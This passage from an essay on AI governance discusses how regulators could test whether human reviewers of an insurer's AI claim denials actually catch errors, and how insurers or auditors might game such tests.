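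Official standards could make such tests routine. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for AI, including measures and procedures for human oversight. A standard that covered only procedures would let insurers certify a ceremonial review if it was well documented.

Setting a pass mark would be difficult, though, because, as Baum and Laux point out, nobody has an objective measure of what is "safe enough". A standard could instead require organisations to have their reviewers tested and to publish the results, leaving regulators and customers to decide what is acceptable. Laux has also argued that standards should require disclosure of overseers' performance.

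For the claims queue, a useful disclosure might read: "In March, an auditor chosen by the regulator planted 60 wrong denials in our queue without warning. Our reviewers caught 34." The insurer should also report the false-override rate and give separate results for wrong payments, because a combined figure could hide poor performance on one kind of error.

### Cost, secrecy and cheating

Outside tests cost money. At 72 seconds per claim, a test with 60 wrong recommendations and 300 correct ones would take a reviewer about seven hours. Preparing it would take longer, because somebody has to alter the files convincingly and confirm the right answers. But a single audit can inform every customer, none of whom could run one alone. The cost seems reasonable for a large insurer.

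Testing with invented cases makes less sense for an employer that uses AI to screen ten applicants a year, because the test would involve more invented cases than real ones. Green would apply his requirements only when the stakes are high enough. A small employer could instead have an outsider reread its few real decisions.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem because claim files contain medical records, and companies want to protect their software. Schlicker and colleagues note that privacy and intellectual property rules can leave secondary cues incomplete. But the auditor can examine the files in confidence and publish only the results. Testing reviewers requires only the AI's recommendations and the screen on which reviewers see them, not the AI's source code.

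An auditor may also be reluctant to fail a client that might hire it again. Suppose one auditor in three passes everybody, and the others apply the test honestly. About 93% of real reviews then pass, but so do 40% of ceremonial ones. A customer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a review was real can be only 70% sure after it passes, instead of the 90% if every auditor were honest. Rotating auditors regularly, as Laux suggests, would reduce the temptation to pass clients, and a regulator could reduce it further by choosing the auditor itself and charging the insurer. Customers would then have to trust the regulator, but they could at least check whether its auditors ever fail anyone.

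Finally, the insurer may deceive the auditor. Schlicker and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of deliberately deceptive cues. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in official tests than on the road. An insurer could similarly cut its reviewers' workload during the week of the audit. If half of the insurers with ceremonial reviews learned the date and then passed as often as those with real reviews, a pass would raise the customer's estimate that the reviews are real from 50% to only 64%.

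Auditors can spread the planted claims over the whole year and also compare review times during the test with those in the insurer's ordinary logs. If reviewers spent six minutes on each claim during the audit and 72 seconds in every other week, the regulator should throw out the result. The insurer could pass this check by allowing six minutes per claim all year, but then its customers would get the more careful review.
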